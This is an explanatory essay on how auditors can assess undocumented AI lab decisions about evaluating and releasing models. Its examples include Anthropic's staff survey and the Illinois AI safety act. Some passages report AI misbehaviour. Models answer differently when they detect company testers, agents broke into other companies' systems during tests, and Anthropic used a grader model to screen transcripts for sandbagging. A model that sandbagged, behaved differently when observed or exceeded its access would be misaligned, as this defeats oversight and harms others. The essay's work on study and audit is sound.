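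A missing record is more suspicious when an organization has promised to keep it. OpenAI's promise covers its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning but does not clearly cover the chief executive's, so a missing record of the group's reasoning would be more suspicious than a missing record of the chief executive's. The hypothetical laboratory never required minutes, so their absence is weak evidence against its managers.

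The situation is different if a record existed and then disappeared. US federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to lost electronic evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three findings a court must make before it can act: that the party should have preserved the information because it expected litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace the information.

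*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that what the court may do next depends on intent. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge or jury may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Before the rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed that inference when a party was merely negligent.

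Intent matters because a careless company loses helpful and harmful messages alike, so the loss is weak evidence of what they contained. Someone who deletes messages on purpose has probably decided that they look bad. The auditor should therefore infer nothing about the contents of chats that software deleted on schedule. If a manager deleted them by hand after the audit began, the auditor can reasonably infer that the manager had something to hide. The manager may not have been hiding a failure to review the results, though, since people also delete insults and complaints about their boss.

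The article adds that breaking some other duty to keep records, such as a company policy, may suggest intent if the party knew about the duty and usually obeyed it. An auditor should therefore be more suspicious if a laboratory kept its chats for eleven model clearances and lost them for the twelfth than if it had never kept any.

Rule 37(e) applies to litigation and does not itself create a duty to preserve evidence. Google had such a duty when its chats disappeared, but an AI company facing a voluntary audit may not. The auditor can write one into the contract. The auditor can also borrow the rule's milder remedies by describing the loss in the report and giving no weight to the company's account of what the missing messages said. Before using these remedies, it is worth asking the recipients for copies, because under the rule information isn't lost if a copy exists elsewhere.

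### Four conclusions for the 18-task case

A conclusion should cover both of the laboratory's rules, the 20-task limit and the managers' review of the results, and name the evidence for each. It should also disclose any evidence that contradicts it. PCAOB rules require auditors to keep such evidence in their files, along with enough detail for an experienced auditor unconnected to the work to understand what they did and found. An audit of an undocumented decision needs a file that meets at least that standard.

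Each of the following conclusions assumes different evidence. For the first, the auditor has a clean testing history, a manager's question to a tester, and two accounts that seem independent.

The laboratory complied with both rules. The model solved 18 of 40 tasks, and the auditor found no earlier run that scored 20 or more. Two managers opened the results 35 minutes before the call, and one of them asked a tester about task 31. Two managers separately recalled discussing the tester's answer on the call, and said they had not compared their accounts. Nobody took minutes. The auditor did not establish whether the managers would have refused a model that solved 20 tasks.

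The last sentence stops readers from assuming that "complied" includes reliance. If a re-grading that evening raised the score to 21, the auditor should report this and conclude separately on what the laboratory did next. The auditor should also ask for more evidence before using this wording about a more dangerous model. PCAOB guidance likewise requires more evidence about controls as the risk rises.

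A finding of non-compliance can rest on a single log, provided that the auditor has checked which checkpoint it refers to.

> The laboratory did not comply with the 20-task limit. Two days before the call, the same checkpoint solved 22 of the 40 tasks under the laboratory's standard testing instructions, which do not allow staff to discard a completed run. The managers said they had seen only a later score of 18. The auditor found no evidence that they knew about the earlier run.

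This wording establishes the breach without accusing the managers of lying.

A laboratory can also reach a permitted result without following its procedure. Suppose the software kept a recording of the whole call.

> The model solved 18 of 40 tasks, which was below the limit, but the managers breached the framework by clearing it without reviewing the results. Nobody mentions the test in the complete recording of the call. According to the access logs, no manager opened the results before staff got access to the model, and all four managers confirmed that they had not seen or discussed the results elsewhere.

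The breach belongs in the first sentence because a company could otherwise quote "complied" and leave out the rest. If the framework contained only the 20-task limit, the same evidence would support a finding of compliance, with a note that the managers had not looked at the score. The good outcome can't substitute for the review. The PCAOB's 2013 alert similarly warns auditors not to infer that a financial control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts.

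In the last version, the auditor can confirm the score but not what happened on the call.

> The laboratory complied with the 20-task limit. The auditor could not determine whether the managers reviewed the results before clearing the model. Two managers recalled a discussion, but they had talked to each other about it before their interviews. The auditor searched the surviving messages and found none about the score. The framework did not require minutes, and the laboratory had deleted its access logs for that week under its normal 30-day policy. Those logs or a recording of the call might have settled the question.

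Readers need to know where the auditor looked, what was missing and why. If the laboratory had the logs and refused to provide them, the conclusion should open with that refusal. The auditor should avoid writing that there was "no evidence of non-compliance". That would be true even if the auditor had never looked, and many readers would take it to mean that the managers had done the review.

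## Where these methods fail for internal AI evaluation decisions

The hypothetical laboratory has a fixed limit and a test that measures results against it. An auditor at a real AI company may find that its models have become too capable for the test to measure, that someone has changed the limit, or that the staff disagree about whether the limit applied. Each of these problems makes a different method fail.

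### A staff survey in place of a test score

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next of its safety levels, in AI research. In practice, this meant deciding whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its automated tests for this work. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, reports that one experimental set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

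Anthropic therefore based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had already included a section on an internal survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws partly on unpublished material and describes the survey in unusual detail. Anthropic asked 16 participants whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that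 one of the five had never directly answered the question.

An employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted towards clearing the model. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also objected to the wording, because Anthropic had told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4 and had labelled the crucial table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see".

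The follow-up messages are a subtler problem, because Anthropic questioned only the five staff whose answers implied danger. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and might have given a more worrying answer if Anthropic had followed up with them too. Correcting only the mistakes that overstate danger makes a model look safer than the staff think it is. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

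An auditor can fairly easily establish consideration for a survey like this, because it leaves behind questions, answers and messages. Re-performance fails because, months later, the same employees have worked with the model and know how its release turned out, so asking them again wouldn't show what they would have said in February. Outside experts can't replace them because they haven't used the model on the company's own research. The consistency claim then depends on how the auditor interprets 16 old answers. The auditor can't test reliance unless the company decided beforehand how many worrying answers would have changed its finding.

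METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. METR was persuaded by its own tests and by several months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. An auditor can't count that evidence in favour of the decision, because it arrived afterwards. It suggests that the model was safe enough to release, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought the release was right but said that Anthropic's system for deciding it "has broken down", and that every other company's system was worse.

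METR proposes a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long each participant had used the model. An auditor would also want the company to follow up with every participant or none, keep the first answers, and decide in advance what result would count as reaching the threshold. Anthropic expects such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous", so better surveys may not be enough for long.

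### Moving the limit before the decision

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's model solves 22 tasks. On Monday the managers raise the limit from 20 to 24, and on Tuesday they clear the model. Every log will show that the decision met the criteria in force, but that finding has lost most of its value because a company that can adjust its criteria to fit a result never has to breach them. Past decisions also become harder to compare, since the managers made some under one limit and some under another.

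The change may still have been made in good faith, for example, if a tester had shown in the spring that four of the tasks were trivially easy. As with OpenAI's reading of its cyber clause, the auditor should find out whether anyone proposed the new limit before seeing the result.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act only partly addresses this. The enacted text requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore change a criterion on March 1, release a model on March 8 and explain the change on March 31, once it knows how the release went.

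A stricter rule would apply a new criterion only to models whose testing starts after its adoption. Without such a rule, the auditor can report the result under both versions: "The decision complied with the limit adopted on Monday and would have breached the limit it replaced." METR did something similar when it learned that Anthropic planned to revise the report under review. It reviewed the report as it stood on April 27, 2026, wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes, and listed the differences.

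### Disputes over whether a model needed a review

Sometimes the dispute is about whether the company had to review the model at all. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Molo put this to an expert witness on nonprofit organisations, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. But the witness's role was to give an opinion assuming Molo's facts were true, so his answer is not evidence that they were.

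Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports the recorded testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She was concerned that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. This general complaint doesn't establish what he said about GPT-4 Turbo. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI on May 18, after OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. A verdict on that ground doesn't settle whether the allegation about the safety review is true.

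If a manager behaved as Murati described, interviews would be particularly unreliable. Such a manager might tell the testers that the lawyers have waived a review and tell the lawyers that the testers have finished one. Both groups would later give honest, confident and incompatible accounts, and interviewing them separately, normally a safeguard, would only reproduce the contradiction. The auditor would need the messages in which the manager made each statement, or the two groups' notes of what they heard.

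The auditor also needs the rule that determines which models require a review. If that rule existed only as a shared understanding, the consistency claim may be untestable, since each side will remember the version that suits it. It may be easier to test whether the decision was considered, because a genuine review usually leaves some papers or messages.

The company can fix this with little effort by keeping a list of every model or update that it gives to staff or customers, including those it exempts from review. An exemption needs only a name, a date and a line such as "minor update, no new capabilities, no review". The auditor can then compare the list with the settings that control access. If people could use a model that isn't on the list, somebody either forgot to decide whether to review it or preferred not to record the decision.

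### Findings that stay with the lawyers

A company can also investigate a decision thoroughly and publish very little. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed to rehire him four days later. In December, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but the summary OpenAI published in March 2024 is only a few paragraphs long.

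WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. OpenAI's announcement mentions several briefings to the special committee but no written report.

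The board was deciding whether to keep its chief executive, which is very different from judging a model's test results. But WilmerHale had to determine why a group of people decided as they did, which is the hardest question in any audit of an unrecorded decision. It gave a firm answer, but the public can't tell how many witnesses supported that answer, whether any disagreed, or what the documents added. Even if the lawyers did excellent work, a later auditor would have only their conclusion and could not repeat the interviews while memories were fresh.

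The auditor and the company should therefore agree before the first interview who will write the report and who will receive it. The Illinois act settles much of this for the audits it requires. The auditor must produce a signed report that describes the methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The company must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving the report, but may redact that copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

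Legal privilege is not on that list, but the act leaves open whether the auditor may read privileged papers. A company could copy a lawyer into every discussion of test results and then refuse to hand over the messages. The auditor can ask for a log of whatever the company withholds, listing each item's date, author, recipients and general subject, as parties to US lawsuits commonly do. The log won't reveal what the managers said, but it might show, for example, that four of them exchanged nine messages about the model before clearing it.

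### Tests that nobody can repeat exactly

Re-performance depends on materials that AI companies have practical reasons to discard, such as checkpoints, which are large files. If the hypothetical laboratory has deleted the checkpoint its staff tested, the auditor can still re-grade the saved answers and confirm the score of 18, but can no longer test whether the staff ran the model badly, for instance with a broken tool. A neighbouring checkpoint is only a rough substitute, because further training may have changed what the model can do.

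The test software also changes as staff correct tasks, replace the grading program, and update the tools that the model uses. If the original version is gone, the auditor can estimate the effect of these changes by rerunning another model that was tested on it. Suppose the laboratory still has an older model that solved an average of 12 tasks on the original software and now solves an average of 15. The new version is probably about three tasks easier, at least for that model, so a score of 21 for the audited model would be compatible with its original score of 18. This adjustment is crude, because an easier grading rule may help one model more than another, but it is better than comparing 21 with 18 directly.

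A model may also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the person was presented as an AI company employee. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says the researchers can no longer see this in newer models.

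An auditor who repeats a test should copy everything in the original instructions that identified the tester, such as an employee's name or an internal project title. The auditor can then change those details and run the test again. If the model solves 18 tasks for a laboratory employee and 25 for an apparent customer, the original score was recorded accurately but understated what the model could do. That would call the test's adequacy into question, but the managers' decision would still be consistent.

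Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Steinhardt was less convinced, because random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo's view is the more useful one for auditing a past decision, because records of how staff used the model in its first week, if the company kept them, can show whether it did things at work that it had failed to do in the test.

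Those records may also show that staff were using a different setup from the one tested. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argues that published evaluations may not have represented how companies used their models. Chan did not cite a specific case, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off when their agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. A claim about an internal decision should therefore specify the safeguards as well as the checkpoint. If the laboratory tested a model with a filter that blocked dangerous requests and then gave it to staff without the filter, the score applies to a setup the staff never used.

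### AI systems that grade results and draft assessments

AI companies increasingly delegate parts of an evaluation to other models. The second part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of how it looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained versions of Opus 4.6, the final version, and a "helpful-only" version trained without the normal refusals. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded every transcript for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses wherever it had given any score for sandbagging or at least three out of ten for concern.

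This arrangement lets a person correct false alarms but not notice what the grader missed. An auditor could check for misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If the grader had passed 950 of the 1,000 and the auditor found nothing wrong in 100 of them, the grader could still have missed something in up to about 28 of the 950, or nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether this matters depends on the claim, since a few missed refusals could change a score of 18 out of 40 but would hardly affect an average over thousands of tasks.

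*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* raises a more basic objection, that it is circular to use a tool to look for a fault the tool may be causing. The objection is weaker when one model grades another, as Sonnet 4.5 did here, but two models from the same company could miss the same problems. Adding a grader model from a different company would help, as would planting a few transcripts with known sandbagging to see whether the grader catches them.

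The auditor may have to rely on AI tools too, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Chan told reporters that the AI tools used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable", so an auditor shouldn't conclude from a model's summary that a breach occurred without checking the underlying entries.

These methods are also harder to apply when an AI system drafts the assessment that managers approve. Suppose a model reads the test log and writes two pages explaining why a score of 18 is acceptable, and a manager signs them a minute later. The document is evidence of what the model wrote, though it may be accurate and look like a record of deliberation. Interviewing the manager cannot reveal how they weighed points they never wrote and perhaps never read. As with a ticked approval box, the auditor needs separate evidence that the manager paid attention, such as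 a correction or a rejected draft. The company should also keep the instructions given to the model, because "summarise the results" and "write a justification for release" produce very different drafts.

### What the Illinois act lets an auditor see

All these remedies require access. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the duty to hire an auditor begins. The enacted version keeps the right of access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but lets the developer restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers.

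The audit clause doesn't mention interviews. "Materials" most naturally means documents and data, and a manager who declined to meet the auditor could point out that the clause doesn't expressly oblige employees to answer questions. The auditor could reasonably reply that the act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which asking people questions is routine. The act also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could hardly judge whether an executive had real power to stop a release without speaking to that executive and to the people who might have overruled them. An auditor would be wise to write a right to interviews into the contract rather than wait for a court to settle the point.

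Chiodo considers access to people more important than access to files. He told Krywko that "giving an auditor access to nothing and giving them access to a million documents" has the same effect, because either way they can't get anything done. That is an exaggeration, since a single test log can prove a breach of a numerical limit. It is much closer to the truth when an auditor is checking what managers considered, because somebody usually has to explain which documents the managers had in front of them.

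The restrictions on notes could cause as much trouble as the silence about interviews. An auditor who reads 500 messages on the company's premises and leaves without notes can't later show another auditor how those messages support the conclusion. The legislature evidently expected notes to exist, because it exempted auditors' notes and working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state. A workable compromise would be to keep the notes on the premises, in storage that the auditor can return to and the company can't alter.

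The act gives employees less protection than one might expect. It bars retaliation against certain staff who report a danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude a product manager who was on the call. Other whistleblower laws may cover these cases.

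The act does help auditors. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also comply with its framework, so skipping a review described there could itself be a breach. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries need not give reasons, but they are dated and the state holds a copy, so an auditor can check whether the company's later account of an internal decision matches what it told the state.

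### Short notes and longer retention

The most direct remedy for a missing record is to write one, and it doesn't have to be long. In the version of the 18-task case where the test finished at 14:10 and staff got access at 15:40, the managers could have written this in ten minutes:

- Decision: give staff access to the checkpoint whose identifier ends in 7f3a.
- Criterion: fewer than 20 of 40 tasks, under the framework adopted in March.
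- Result: 18 solved. The model refused two tasks, which we counted as failures.
- Doubts: one tester thinks the grading program may have missed some correct answers.
- What would have changed the decision: a score of 20 or more.
- Decided by the four research managers on the 15:00 call. Written at 15:30.

An auditor could use the first three lines to test consistency almost immediately. The fourth is good evidence of consideration, because people who hadn't discussed the results would be unlikely to know about the tester's doubt. It also raises the awkward question of why the managers didn't wait for a re-grading. The fifth line is only their word about what they would have done. It would be stronger evidence if they had written it before the test finished, when they didn't yet know which answer would be convenient.

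Notes need the underlying data to support them. If a company deletes its chats after 30 days and an auditor visits once a year, the chats about roughly eleven-twelfths of the year's decisions will be gone. A sensible rule would be to keep the evidence for each decision until the audit covering it is complete. That evidence includes the test logs, the model's answers, the version of the grading program, the access records and the messages among the people who decided. The company would need to save only the checkpoints on which a decision depended.

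METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey shows why the original data matters even when a company has recorded its conclusion. Anthropic's published statement about the 16 employees was wrong in one respect. METR could identify the error because Anthropic had the individual answers and told METR about the follow-up messages.

### Objections to keeping records

One objection is that people speak less freely when someone is taking notes. Fear of an auditor already leads some employees to censor themselves, and a manager who knows the note will include a line for doubts may decide not to raise any. The company's decisions could then get worse even as its records improved. The objection is strong against publishing a verbatim transcript of every call but weaker against a six-line note that attributes no remarks to anyone, and a company can reduce the problem further by letting testers file their doubts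 directly. Some loss of candour is still likely, and a company with very few people on each call can't fully disguise who said what.

Lawyers, by contrast, worry that a note will be used as evidence in court. Under the Illinois act, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, but it doesn't limit negligence claims under other laws.

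A company may want to avoid keeping notes even though a note only reveals a breach that has already happened, because it would prefer the breach to stay hidden. A stronger reason to keep notes is that they can help careful managers show their good faith. But a company that often ignores its criteria gains nothing from this protection, and would sensibly keep no notes if it had the choice. Voluntary record-keeping therefore puts the more careful companies at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for making notes compulsory.

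The most serious objection is that notes encourage staged paperwork. Anyone can decide on commercial grounds and write the criteria afterwards, and a language model could produce the six lines above in seconds. Once everybody knows which items an auditor looks for, finding them in a note is only weak evidence about the discussion.

An auditor can make staging riskier by checking notes against evidence that is harder to invent, such as the tester's original message about the grading program. The company could also record all its decision calls and let the auditor open a few at random. These random checks would usually catch repeated staging but miss a single case. If the company made 20 decisions in a year and staged the notes for ten of them, an auditor who checked four recordings would miss every staged note about 4% of the time. If it staged just one, the auditor would catch it one time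 in five. Recording also brings back the problem of candour, because everyone on the call would know they were being recorded.

### Evaluators in the room

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could replace much of this work because someone who hears a discussion doesn't have to reconstruct it. According to Krywko, the evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Krywko reported on September 17 that the field still had no standard for rigorous audits, so the value of both pledges depends on terms that nobody has written yet.

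Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the evaluators mainly to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they could also make it much easier to establish whether managers considered a score. An evaluator on the managers' call would know whether anyone mentioned it, so auditors would not need to estimate how much six months had distorted anyone's memory.

The critics Krywko interviewed doubt that such evaluators would remain independent. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators every few months would reduce the risk, but newcomers take time to learn which meetings matter. Chiodo believes an audit team needs expertise to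 match every role in the development team, which would make frequent rotation expensive.

The other dispute is over publication. Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to determine what companies redact. The proposal still improves on existing practice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic held a general right to veto publication. Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. If evaluators could state publicly how much the company had removed and on what grounds, readers could at least see when the redactions covered the reasons for a decision.

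Even an independent evaluator can attend only the meetings they know about. Managers who dislike being watched may decide informally beforehand and hold the official call for show. The evaluator can look for this by comparing the calls they attended with the access settings and asking about any model that staff could use before its call.

An evaluator who joins the call while the test is still running can learn more than an auditor who arrives later, though not what the managers would have done with a different score. The evaluator can ask each manager to write down, separately, the lowest score at which they would refuse the model. If all four sealed answers are 20 and the managers clear the model after it solves 18, the answers make it more plausible that they relied on the score than any later interview could. If the model solves 21 and they clear it anyway, the evaluator can show them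 the answers they wrote.
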